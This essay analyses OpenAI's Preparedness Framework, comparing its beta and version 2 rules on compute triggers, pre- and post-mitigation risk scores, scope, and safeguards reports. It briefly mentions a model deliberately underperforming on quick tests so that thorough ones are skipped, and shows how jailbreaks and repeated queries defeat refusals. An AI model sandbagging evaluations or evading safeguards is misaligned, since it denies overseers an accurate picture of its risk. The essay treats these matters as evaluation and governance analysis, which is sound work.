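A defender of effective compute could reply that the measure should already include all of these gains. The 2020 definition is based on capability, so if GPT-4o would have needed 9x the compute to match o1, then o1 has about 9x GPT-4o's effective compute. The developer would have to test o1 no matter how little training it had added. On this view, the mistake is to use an efficiency factor that leaves out post-training.

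The developer can't know the figure is 9x until it has tested o1, so the compute trigger becomes as circular as the beta's general duty to catch capability changes. In both cases, the developer could partly address the problem by using a quick automated test to decide when a slow one is due.

The estimated gain depends on which quick test is used. With a large thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain was four times as large on a maths competition as on GPQA Diamond, a difference of two doublings. On personal writing, OpenAI reportedly found little improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview, so the gain measured on a writing benchmark would have been close to 1x. Using loss, or the related measure perplexity, would avoid the choice of benchmark, but these measure how well a model predicts text, not how well it solves long problems. A model could become much better at breaking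 into computers while its score on the chosen test barely changes.

### OpenAI's argument from faster improvement

In version 2, OpenAI says that reasoning advances can unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". It gives this as a reason for automated evaluations that can keep up with more frequent releases. OpenAI does not cite it there as a reason for dropping the compute rule, but if small amounts of training can produce large gains, a rule based on the amount of training will miss some of them.

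Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although the exact figures are uncertain. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. A rule that counted only the increase in physical compute from one model to the next would not have required a test of GPT-5.

This case was not unusual. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than 3x its training compute, which is at most one completed doubling. If physical compute rose by the full 3x over that period, efficiency gains of 3x a year would bring the total for effective compute to five completed doublings, and gains of 10x a year would bring it to nine. Most of the tests would then depend mainly on an estimated factor and only slightly on the operations that a company can count.

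Some evidence also suggests that progress as a whole sped up. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capability index before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, though Ho and colleagues also dated it to April 2024, several months before those models took off. Their method also wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, when they tested it on artificial data that contained none. Together, these results are fairly weak evidence that reasoning training caused the change.

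The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only the final training runs and leaves out the experiments that led to them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the company probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. GPT-5's smaller final run may mean only that more of the work happened earlier.

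Epoch AI also expected the drop to be temporary. It thought OpenAI had chosen a smaller model because it faced competition and lacked time and suitable training data. If post-training kept growing at the same rate, it would take up a large part of the budget in not much more than a year, and Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* shows GPT-6 Astra at the top of the capability index in September 2026, but readers cannot tell from a capability score how much compute OpenAI used.

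OpenAI's argument is persuasive against using compute as the only trigger, but the beta already had others. It had a general duty to catch capability changes, which covered improvements that needed little training, and it listed major algorithmic breakthroughs separately. Faster progress is a good reason to add triggers but a weaker reason to remove the compute trigger, because a model with 15x the effective compute of the last one still needs testing even if smaller updates do too.

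### What a compute trigger still does well

A developer has to reserve chips and time before a large training run, so it knows roughly how much physical compute the run will use. If it has also settled on an efficiency factor, it can work out when each test will be due. In the 15x example, the evaluation team could plan tests at 13%, 27% and 53% of the run and book outside experts for them, but it could not schedule in advance a test triggered by an unexpected jump in capability.

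Compute is also useful because measuring it doesn't depend on capability tests, which are unreliable. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends compute as a first filter to identify models that need closer study. It notes that researchers have trouble proving that a model lacks an ability, and that slight changes to a prompt can produce very different results. If a developer uses a quick test to decide whether to run a thorough one, a poor prompt or deliberate underperformance by the model could lead the developer to skip the thorough test.

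Counting effective compute leaves less to the developer's judgement, but the developer still has some discretion in choosing the efficiency factor. By choosing a factor of 3x instead of 10x, a company can reduce five tests to three without changing the model. It could limit this discretion by publishing its reference method and factor in advance, or by counting only physical compute and testing at smaller increases. OpenAI did neither in the beta. To check the count, outsiders would also need to know how much compute each model used, which Epoch AI had to estimate for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

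## The beta's scorecard of risk before and after mitigation

Under the 2023 beta, OpenAI was supposed to record a model's pre-mitigation and post-mitigation risk levels in its Scorecard each time it tested the model. If a repeat test changed a rating by one level, OpenAI could have to delay a release or tighten its security.

### What the Scorecard looked like

OpenAI included a template in the beta, with made-up levels:

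| Category | Pre-mitigation risk | Post-mitigation risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Low | Low |
| Persuasion | Medium | Low |
| Model autonomy | Medium | Low |
| Unknown unknowns | Low | Low |

The beta defines all four levels for each of the four named categories. In persuasion, for example, a model is at Medium if its content is about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper. It is at High if it is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and at Critical if it can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

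"Unknown unknowns" are catastrophic risks that OpenAI has not yet identified. The beta does not define Low or High for them, and it is hard to see how it could. A Low in that row presumably means only that nobody has found a new danger yet.

A model's overall risk level is the highest level it receives in any of the four categories. The model in the template would be Medium before mitigation and Low after it.

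The template also lists tests that might support each level. In one autonomy test, the model completes some share of freelance jobs with scaffolding and assistance, but none once its mitigations are in place. OpenAI wrote "X%" where the results would go. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an early reaction on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the beta "clearly underspecified", partly because all of its tests were illustrative and OpenAI had not yet launched the Scorecard.

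### The worst known case

OpenAI promised to run the same evaluations on two versions of each model. To find the pre-mitigation risk level, it would test models without safety measures, using both base models with tailored prompts and versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question. It called this the "worst known case". Someone planning a cyberattack might specialise a model for that purpose, so testing only an all-purpose assistant could underestimate the danger. Critics later disputed how much of this fine-tuning OpenAI did.

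To find the post-mitigation level, OpenAI would test the model with its safety measures in place and again look for the worst known case. Testers were therefore supposed to try to defeat the safeguards, not just check that the model refused direct requests for something harmful.

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's public report on that model's safety, describes a single biology experiment that covers both versions. Experts and novices answered questions about creating a biological threat, and OpenAI randomly assigned them to use only the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o trained to answer without refusing. The difference between the internet group and the research-version group shows how much the model's knowledge helps. The difference between the two GPT-4o groups shows roughly how much of that help the released model withholds.

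How bad the worst known case looks depends on the testers' skill. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) describes METR's tests of an early checkpoint of o1. With simple scaffolding, o1 seemed to do worse than a publicly available model. METR then adapted the scaffolding slightly, for instance by letting o1 choose among six options at each step. With these changes, o1 overtook the best public model and performed about as well as people given two hours per task. Even then, METR estimated that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because o1 had used its tools incorrectly.

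OpenAI's own tests of o1 met similar objections. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz thought the model scored so "unreasonably poorly" on many of the Preparedness tests that he would not take them seriously as a measure of its ability. One result supports him. o1 solved 13% of university-level hacking challenges, while the earlier o1-preview solved 25%. OpenAI attributed the gap in its hacking results largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. But the version of o1 it tested was not the final one, and according to OpenAI's web version of the card, later training improved how well o1 followed instructions, so the released model might have scored higher. OpenAI decided that the earlier results still applied.

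OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* describes custom scaffolds for the Preparedness tests of deep research, a ChatGPT tool that carries out long investigations online. Such work makes the worst known case worse, which is the purpose of the standard, but it also makes levels harder to compare over time, because better testing alone can raise a level.

### What OpenAI used each level for

OpenAI planned to use the pre-mitigation level to guide security and decide which mitigations to develop. It had to base its security on what the model could do without safeguards, because thieves who copy a model's weights can train away its refusals and use it where OpenAI cannot monitor them.

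The post-mitigation level determined whether OpenAI could release the model or keep developing it. Together, the two levels had these effects:

| Pre-mitigation | Post-mitigation | Stronger security? | Release? | Further development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Medium | Not required | Allowed | Allowed |
| High | Medium | Required | Allowed | Allowed |
| High | High | Required | Not allowed | Allowed |
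| Critical | Medium | Required | Allowed | Allowed, with evidence of alignment |
| Critical | High | Required | Not allowed | Allowed, with evidence of alignment |
| Critical | Critical | Required | Not allowed | Safety work only |

The evidence of alignment had to show that the model would not start Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

On paper, OpenAI could release a model with Critical abilities if its safeguards brought the post-mitigation level down to Medium. The rule therefore depended heavily on OpenAI's ability to measure that level accurately.

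### When persuasion reaches High

One of the beta's two example scenarios follows the persuasion category through a re-assessment. OpenAI has just trained a new model, and the Preparedness team's monthly report raises the model's pre-mitigation risk level to High, with evidence from evaluations. The team might, for example, have used a test from the template that measures how far political articles by the model change people's beliefs, compared with articles by human writers.

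The chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) accepts the evidence, so OpenAI can't release the model until its post-mitigation level falls to Medium, and must protect it from theft by the groups most likely to want it. For persuasion, OpenAI expects these to include foreign disinformation groups.

The Preparedness team then draws up mitigations with other teams at OpenAI. The SAG agrees to the plan, and its chair passes it to OpenAI's leadership for a decision. The board receives all the documents and could overrule the leadership, but in this example it doesn't.

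After that, the Preparedness team keeps testing the model with and without mitigations. Its risk level stays at High without them and at Medium with them for the rest of development. An outside audit confirms the result, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found", and OpenAI approves the release.

The mitigations in this scenario might make the model refuse to write political propaganda without making it any less persuasive, so OpenAI would have to keep the extra security. The scenario ends at release and doesn't cover what happens if users later find a way around the refusals. OpenAI's promise not to "continue with deployment" while the risk is too high could apply to a model already in use, but the beta doesn't explain how.

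### The levels OpenAI published

In the beta, OpenAI promised to make reports and decisions visible to its board and within the company, but it did not explicitly promise to publish the Scorecard. A critical post about GPT-4o on GreaterWrong, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, notes that before August 2024 it was unclear whether system cards would include the results.

They did appear there, as a snapshot for each model:

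| Model | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Persuasion | Autonomy | Post-mitigation levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Low | Low (biological threats) | Medium | Low | Not shown on the scorecard |
| o1 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Same as pre-mitigation |
| o3-mini | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Not shown on the scorecard |

The levels in the four category columns are all pre-mitigation levels. None of the published ratings covers unknown unknowns.

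GPT-4o only just reached Medium for persuasion. OpenAI set thresholds in advance and compared the model's political articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The model was not more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive than the human writing in three of twelve comparisons. Its voice version was rated Low. In a study with more than 3,800 participants, the model's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human recordings did, and its spoken conversations 65% as much as human conversations.

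OpenAI rated o1 Medium for CBRN because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It judged that o1 did not enable non-experts to create one, since they would still lack hands-on laboratory skills. OpenAI made the same judgement about o1-preview. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* questions the evidence for that judgement, because OpenAI was still developing a laboratory test of it.

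For o1, OpenAI did give post-mitigation levels, but the SAG set them equal to the pre-mitigation levels "to err on the side of caution". As a result, readers could not use the second rating to judge how well the safeguards worked.

According to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, o3-mini was the first model to reach Medium for autonomy, because of better coding and research engineering. OpenAI's website shows one level per category for o3-mini, directly above the rule that ties deployment to the post-mitigation score. Those levels come from the SAG's classification of the pre-mitigation model, so a reader could easily mistake them for post-mitigation scores.

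The confusion was harmless for these models, because a model at Medium without any safeguards already meets the condition for release. OpenAI also published Preparedness findings for deep research and GPT-4.5 before it replaced the beta. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, which implies that neither deep research nor GPT-4.5 had reached High. OpenAI apparently never had to use the post-mitigation score for its intended purpose of deciding whether a dangerous model could be released.

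### Why OpenAI dropped the post-mitigation score

In the change log of version 2, OpenAI calls re-running capability evaluations on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach". It doesn't explain the flaw there, but an example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about a dangerous subject, and OpenAI regards 60% useful answers as a sign that a model has reached High. Without safeguards, the model gives useful answers to 80%. OpenAI then trains it to refuse 99% of the questions. It answers 10 of them, and 8 of the answers are useful:

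1,000 × 0.01 × 0.80 = 8, a score of 0.8%

The model now looks harmless. Then someone discovers a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the refusals, and it works on 90% of the questions:

1,000 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 720, a score of 72%

The model and its safeguards were the same in both tests. The test that gave 0.8% measured how often the model refused one particular set of questions, which is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get from it.

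An attacker may be able to get an answer without a jailbreak by repeating the question. If the model has a 1% chance of answering each time and the attempts are independent, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts are probably not independent, since a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again, but testing each question only once misses this risk.

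It also misses safeguards that work outside the model. Suppose OpenAI monitors accounts and bans this attacker after 20 attempts. The chance of an answer falls from 63% to 18%, but the model's test score stays at 0.8%. The beta suggested restricting a model to trusted users as a way to lower the post-mitigation level. That could be an excellent safeguard, but it wouldn't change how the model answers test questions.

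OpenAI's results for o1 show similar problems. The model gave safe answers to 100% of standard requests for disallowed content but only 92% of a harder set. In a public contest, 6% of attempts to get harmful text from it succeeded, and OpenAI found that o1's answers were longer and more detailed once someone got past its refusals. These tests covered ordinary harmful content such as violence, not the catastrophic risks in the Scorecard, but they show how much a refusal rate depends on who is asking and how.

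In the biology tests, 46 experts compared answers from several models with answers by human experts. OpenAI left out the combined results for the post-mitigation models because those models consistently refused at certain stages. In another test, OpenAI asked o1-preview to find a published virus genome online and report its beginning. The post-mitigation version succeeded in 100% of attempts and the pre-mitigation version in none. Safety measures are unlikely to explain this gap. OpenAI had given the two versions different post-training, which could also have affected their scores.

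In the beta's defence, it told testers to look for the worst known case after mitigation too, so a tester who knew about the jailbreak in the example should have used it and recorded 72%. But the beta didn't say how far testers should go. If they also fine-tuned the model until it stopped refusing, they would get 80%, the same as without safeguards, and the post-mitigation score would be pointless for a model that users can't fine-tune. Short of that, the score depends on how much skill, time and access testers assume an attacker has, and the Scorecard had no place to record that assumption.

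A score of this kind can also go out of date overnight if someone finds a new jailbreak that raises the risk, and again a week later if OpenAI finds a fix that lowers it.

In version 2, OpenAI instead assesses each safeguard separately and compiles the evidence in a Safeguards Report. For example, it might measure how much effort red-teamers need to get around refusals and how many harmful requests the monitoring system catches.

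### What the single score was good for

With a post-mitigation level for every category, anyone with access to the Scorecard could have compared the remaining risk of two models and seen how much OpenAI was relying on its safeguards. If every safeguard failed, a model rated Medium both before and after mitigation would still be safe enough to release, but one that mitigation had lowered from High to Medium would not.

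Version 2 keeps the idea of net risk but not the figure. The SAG assesses the risk that remains "net of safeguards" and recommends whether to go ahead. If a model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI commits to publishing information about its safeguards, though it may redact or summarise this. If OpenAI released two such models, the public might learn that it considered both sets of safeguards sufficient, but not which model had more remaining risk.

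OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying they "were not operationally involved" in its Preparedness work. The GreaterWrong post had argued more bluntly eight months earlier that the Medium thresholds didn't matter at all. That was largely true of pre-mitigation risk, since OpenAI's obligations began at High. But Medium was the highest post-mitigation risk level at which OpenAI could release a model, so dropping it also removed the old target for safeguards.

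The lower levels had also given readers some sense of progress, such as the rise in autonomy from Low for o1 to Medium for o3-mini, well before any model reached High. The first system card under version 2, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, gives the SAG's conclusion that neither model reached High in any of the three categories. Readers have to work out how close the models came from the individual test results.

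The flaw OpenAI identified is a good reason to stop calculating the post-mitigation score by re-running capability tests, but a weaker reason to stop giving a score at all. The SAG could have set a level by judgement after reviewing all the evidence on safeguards, much as it had set o1's levels without relying on the refusals in its tests. That level would have been less precise than it looked and might have hidden important differences, such as between protection against novices and against professional hackers, but OpenAI could have published it alongside the detailed evidence. The public lost less than the beta's design suggests, because the published scorecards had never given a post-mitigation level that measured the effect of the safeguards.

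### Old name or new document?

OpenAI has described the Scorecard's replacement in two ways. In its announcement of version 2, OpenAI describes Capabilities Reports as "formerly known as the 'Preparedness Scorecard'". The version 2 change log, dated the same day, instead lists the company's plan to "establish" both Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports as a key change. In a footnote, OpenAI adds that adopting the two reports parallels Anthropic's updated policy, a comparison that also makes the reports sound new.

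The announcement fits what OpenAI had been publishing, since the scorecards in its system cards mostly listed what a model could do before mitigation, and a Capabilities Report covers much the same material. The change log better fits the beta's original plan, which was for the Scorecard to be a running record with two risk levels in every row. A Capabilities Report instead covers one model before deployment, and a separate document covers the safeguards.

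## Which models and updates the 2025 version covers

In version 2, OpenAI replaced the beta's testing schedule with a rule about scope. The framework requires capability evaluations only for deployments it covers, and OpenAI must run them before going ahead. This rule is the main re-assessment trigger, because an update to an already-tested model needs new tests only if the update itself falls within the scope.

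OpenAI doesn't set the rule out in steps, but it works roughly like this:

1. Is OpenAI planning a new deployment or a change to an existing one? If not, only step 4 can apply.
2. Does the deployment have a "plausible chance" of reaching a High or Critical threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement? If not, the framework doesn't cover it.
3. Does an existing Safeguards Report address the risks of every threshold the deployment might reach? If so, the framework doesn't cover it. If the risks of even one threshold are unaddressed, it does.
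4. If the model is still in development, do OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that it could pose a severe risk before release? If so, OpenAI selects a checkpoint, and the framework covers that.
5. If the answer is still unclear, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides.

OpenAI adds four examples of covered deployments, which help with steps 2 and 3.

The rule applies to deployments rather than models, so the same model can be covered several times, for instance at launch and again when customers gain the ability to fine-tune it. An undeployed model is covered only through step 4. OpenAI doesn't define "deployment", but one of its examples includes agents that only its own staff use, so the term can't mean only public releases.

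### What counts as a plausible chance

OpenAI does not attach a probability to "plausible". Someone has to judge plausibility before the formal tests, probably from forecasts, quick checks and results for similar models. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require testing, so the rule needs less evidence than the beta's duty to catch capability changes.

The minimum probability that counts as plausible matters a lot when updates are frequent. Suppose OpenAI ships 50 updates a year, each with an independent 2% chance of taking a model over a threshold. The probability of at least one crossing in a year would be 64% (1 − 0.98^50), even though it would seem fair to call a crossing from any one update implausible.

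The rule depends on how close a deployment is to a threshold, and the size of the improvement matters only indirectly. If a score of 60% on some test would suggest that a model has reached High, a model that improves from 10% to 20% may still be far out of scope, while one that improves from 55% to 58% could well be in scope. This is because the test is imprecise and the true threshold may be nearer than it looks. Under the beta, the larger improvement would have been the more obvious reason to test.

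Only the thresholds in the three tracked categories count. One of the main complaints in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* is that the framework applies only to specific dangers that OpenAI can name and measure. Unusual persuasiveness, for example, would not bring a model within scope. If the model was also a frontier model, the framework would cover it, but the required tests would not measure its persuasiveness.

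### The four examples

The simplest example is "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, such as o1 or o3. Because the rule covers every such model, OpenAI doesn't have to argue about probabilities each time it launches a major one, and outsiders can more easily notice a missed evaluation.

OpenAI doesn't define "frontier model" in version 2. When it announced the version, it promised to keep publishing its findings with "each frontier model release", as it had done for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. That list includes a small model (o3-mini) and two agents built for particular kinds of work, so OpenAI seemed to use the term broadly. The newer Frontier Governance Framework takes its definitions from the law, but OpenAI explains there that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on "specific legal compute thresholds". The amount of compute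 used to train a model therefore doesn't determine whether it is a frontier model under version 2.

The framework also covers agentic systems, which use tools to work through tasks in many steps, if they represent a "substantial increase in the capability frontier", including "significant agents deployed only internally". A system is more than a model, so OpenAI could bring a deployment into scope by putting much better scaffolding around a model it hasn't retrained. The example doesn't make clear whose frontier counts. If it means the best system anywhere, a great advance for OpenAI could fall outside the example because a competitor already has a better agent. OpenAI's own frontier is the more sensible comparison, since the question is whether OpenAI's existing tests and safeguards are good enough.

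The 2025 version also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding significant new features. Such a change counts if it makes either the existing Capabilities Report or the existing Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable". To decide this, OpenAI has to compare the new conditions with those it assumed when it wrote the reports, which is much easier if it recorded its assumptions. The reports should contain some of them, because a Safeguards Report should list any notable limitations in its evidence and a Capabilities Report should include observations that affect how to interpret the results.

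The last example is an incremental update or distilled model with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". If OpenAI expects a large improvement, the deployment doesn't fit this example, though it would probably meet the general test or count as a frontier model. OpenAI seems to assume that most updates are minor. But it can't discover an unexpected increase without measuring the model, and version 2 requires the automated tests only for models the framework already covers. OpenAI may well also run those tests on minor updates, since they take little effort, but the framework doesn't require it to.

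### Models derived from weaker ones

A footnote to this last example covers models that OpenAI makes by distilling, fine-tuning or quantizing an earlier model (quantizing means storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware). If OpenAI has determined that the original model was below High, the new one "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly.

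The reasoning is strongest for quantizing, which usually makes a model slightly less capable. A distilled model is also normally weaker than its teacher, though further training can change that. The reasoning is weakest for fine-tuning, because its purpose is often to make a model better at something.

The footnote's literal wording covers only safety measures, not evaluations. But OpenAI attached it to an example of what the framework covers, so it probably meant that these models don't usually need a new evaluation either. Otherwise OpenAI would have to run the full evaluation suite on every quantized copy of a harmless model.

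The exemption also depends on an earlier finding that may be old. A model that OpenAI placed below High two years ago might do much better with current scaffolding. If OpenAI fine-tunes it now, the new model is exempt because of a finding that OpenAI might not reach if it retested the original. The exception for a suspected increase in capability doesn't clearly cover this case, since better scaffolding would improve both the original and the fine-tuned version.

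### Models still in development

OpenAI commits to covering "an appropriate checkpoint" if its forecasts and threat models show that a model could pose a severe risk during development, before any external deployment. This clause is needed because OpenAI must have safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, and it would find out too late if it tested only finished models.

Version 2 commits OpenAI to selecting a checkpoint to test, but does not specify how far into training it should be or whether OpenAI should test another one later. The beta had required evaluations throughout training, including after effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Version 2 also requires the checkpoint test only after a forecast of danger. If a model unexpectedly becomes much better at hacking halfway through training, the clause does not require OpenAI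 to test it.

By September 2026, OpenAI was proposing a broader requirement. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not it has forecast a severe risk. OpenAI presented these ideas as early guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

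The SAG can settle unclear cases involving models in development as well as deployments. OpenAI doesn't specify who must bring such a case to the SAG, or when. A team confident that its update is minor may not consider the case unclear, so the SAG might never hear of it.

### Five invented cases

If OpenAI distils a small model from a large one that was below High in every category, the footnote applies, and OpenAI can release the small model without further measures unless it has reason to suspect a jump in capability. If the large model was at High in biology, the footnote doesn't apply, and the small model could plausibly have kept much of the large model's knowledge. Whether the small model is covered then depends on the large model's Safeguards Report. If the small model runs in ChatGPT under the same monitoring, it might pose no risk that the report doesn't already address. If it is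 meant to run on phones without a connection to OpenAI, nobody can monitor requests or ban accounts, so a report that relied on those safeguards would no longer be adequate.

OpenAI might want to let customers fine-tune an older model that it tested at launch and found to be below High. The examples name this kind of change. The launch tests should have used a version that almost never refused, so those results would change little if customers weakened the refusals. But the tests may not have shown what the model could do after a customer trained it on thousands of virology protocols. The footnote doesn't apply, because it concerns models that OpenAI itself fine-tunes. OpenAI could still conclude, without running a test, that the model is too weak for any realistic amount of customer training to plausibly bring it near High.

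Releasing a model's weights is probably the clearest case of the five. If the model was rated below High when it ran on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI would need to repeat the tests with fine-tuning. If it was already rated High, most of its Safeguards Report would become useless, because monitoring, access limits and refusals offer little protection once people have the weights. Removing dangerous material from the training data might still help. OpenAI also couldn't correct a mistake by recalling the weights if somebody later found a better way to use them.

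A coding agent that OpenAI builds only for its own researchers, with no plans to release it, is harder to classify. The example about external deployment doesn't apply, so OpenAI has to ask whether the agent is a substantial advance. It probably is if it can complete projects several times longer than the previous agent could. If it is one of a series of small improvements, OpenAI would have to use the general test, which doesn't exclude internal deployments.

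For this agent, the most relevant category is probably AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in that category if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI requires only security controls at that level, whereas for High in biology it also requires safeguards against misuse, but only before external deployment.

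The rule for cybersecurity is stricter. Before OpenAI deploys a model at High in this category on a large scale internally, it must have safeguards against misalignment, meaning the danger that the model takes harmful actions nobody asked for. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on GreaterWrong, points out that no other category triggers these safeguards. Elsewhere in version 2, OpenAI mentions requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for a model at High in any category, but only as a "potential response" to progress in long-range autonomy. If the coding agent reached High only in self-improvement, OpenAI could reasonably say that the framework required nothing beyond security.

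The last case is a routine monthly update that improves a chat model's tone and fixes some errors in its code. OpenAI expects no significant gain, so the update is out of scope unless an automated test shows a big jump in hacking ability. Slow drift is harder to catch. Suppose a score of 60% would suggest High, the model starts at 50%, and every update adds 2 points. No single update is significant, but the fifth takes the model to 60%. The general test should cover the model before then because it concerns nearness to a threshold, but only if somebody tracks the score.

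### Does a second High model count as new?

Step 3 of the procedure becomes more important as OpenAI completes more Safeguards Reports. If OpenAI has a report for High risk in biology and then develops another model at that level, the scope rule can be read in two ways.

On the narrower reading, the earlier report already covers High biological risk, so the new model is in scope only if it might reach some other threshold. The rule's wording supports this reading, because an exemption for risks that "an existing Safeguards Report" addresses would be nearly pointless if OpenAI had to write a new report for every deployment.

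There is also good evidence for the broader reading, on which a report applies only to the deployment for which OpenAI wrote it. OpenAI says a Safeguards Report should identify how severe harm could come about "for the given deployment". When the SAG judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, it has to consider the capability level in the Capabilities Report, which requires up-to-date test results. The SAG may also find that a covered model has crossed a threshold whose safeguards are already in place, which could hardly happen if those safeguards automatically took the model out of scope.

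The two readings probably conflict less than they first appear to. The 2025 version explicitly covers new frontier models for external release, whatever reports already exist, so each one needs new capability tests. OpenAI can then reuse much of its earlier work on safeguards, and it expects most deployments to need few new safeguards and little extra stress-testing. A minor update or a distilled model that stays at High, behind the same safeguards, can go ahead under the old report.

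This arrangement saves effort, but it can hide a growing risk because High covers a wide range of ability. Suppose safeguards stop 99% of 1,000 attempts to misuse a model, so 10 succeed. If each success has a 1% chance of leading to serious harm, the expected number of harmful events is 0.1. A later model might still be at High but give much better help, raising that chance to 5%. With the same safeguards, the expected number rises to 0.5. OpenAI would need to assess the new model to discover this, and an earlier report that describes the safeguards as adequate would be misleading.

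A report for High doesn't address the risks of Critical, so a model with a plausible chance of reaching Critical is in scope even if OpenAI has High reports for all three categories. In April 2025, OpenAI hadn't specified what safeguards Critical would require, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It still designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity under version 2. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said that a model at this level requires stronger safeguards, so it could not rely only on what it had prepared for High.

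Critical is the highest level, so once OpenAI has Safeguards Reports for both High and Critical risk in cybersecurity, no cybersecurity threshold could bring a later model into scope under the narrower reading. The broader reading would avoid this odd result, which is another reason to prefer it.

### Testing a covered model

Before deploying a covered model, OpenAI runs its full suite of scalable evaluations, which are automated tests. The tests cover every tracked category, so OpenAI also runs the biology tests on a model that is covered because of its hacking ability. This is useful when an update has unexpected side effects.

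OpenAI sets a warning score for each test in advance, which it calls an "indicative threshold". Setting the score beforehand makes it harder to change after seeing a disappointing result. Version 2 does not list the scores.

OpenAI wants its evaluations to have both high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of warnings that turn out to be right, and recall is the share of dangerous models that set off a warning. The two often conflict. Say that OpenAI tests 20 models, 4 of which really have reached High:

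| Indicative threshold | Models above it | Of those, really at High | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 100% |

With the higher threshold, OpenAI raises only two false alarms but misses one of the four dangerous models. With the lower one, it catches all four but has to investigate six harmless models. Recall should matter more here because OpenAI can correct a false alarm with further study, but it may never look again at a model that stayed below the threshold.

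OpenAI then compiles the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, such as test questions that appeared in the model's training data or points lost because a tool kept crashing. The report goes to the SAG, which has three main options.

The SAG can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend the corresponding safeguards, find that it hasn't and recommend no further action, or ask for a deep dive if it needs more evidence. OpenAI describes the second option for cases where the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds. It introduces the options with "these can include", so the SAG could presumably do something else, such as ask for a failed test to be run again.

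The indicative thresholds don't bind the SAG, which has to weigh all the available evidence. It could decide that a model has reached High despite modest scores, perhaps because the testers think they failed to draw out its full capabilities. It could also discount a high score on a flawed test. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help rule out a capability, but a high score doesn't establish that the model has it. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about growing a virus is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, but one that answers them all may still be no help in a laboratory.

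That difference is the reason for deep dives. In a wet-lab study, researchers can watch whether novices complete the work with the model's help. OpenAI also allows the SAG to request "any other activity" as part of a deep dive. The SAG decides when to order deep dives and is not required to order one, even for a model whose scores suggest that it may be near Critical.

OpenAI also commits to starting work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. It did so with Astra in August 2026, after expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations.

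If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI next prepares a Safeguards Report. For this report, OpenAI identifies the ways severe harm could occur, matches each with safeguards, and decides how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach. For instance, to deal with a hacker who wants to automate attacks, OpenAI might train the model to refuse, block suspicious requests, and offer the most capable version only to customers whose identity it has checked. The report should also estimate the remaining risk.

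The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and suggest changes, such as a narrower release. It also considers whether other companies already offer models with similar abilities, and how well those companies protect them. OpenAI asks the SAG to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive" as possible while still reducing the risk. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

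### When testers learn something new after release

OpenAI says its assessments account for the fact that one-time elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. It could do this by leaving a margin. For example, if a model scores 52% against an indicative threshold of 60%, and new scaffolds have typically added 10 points within a year, OpenAI could treat the model as near High from the start. Version 2 doesn't specify a margin, so the SAG has to decide how much to allow.

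The promise to reassess evaluations "as needed" applies to the tests themselves. If someone finds a scaffold that makes models much better at hacking, OpenAI might add it to its tests for the next model without retesting the models it has already released.

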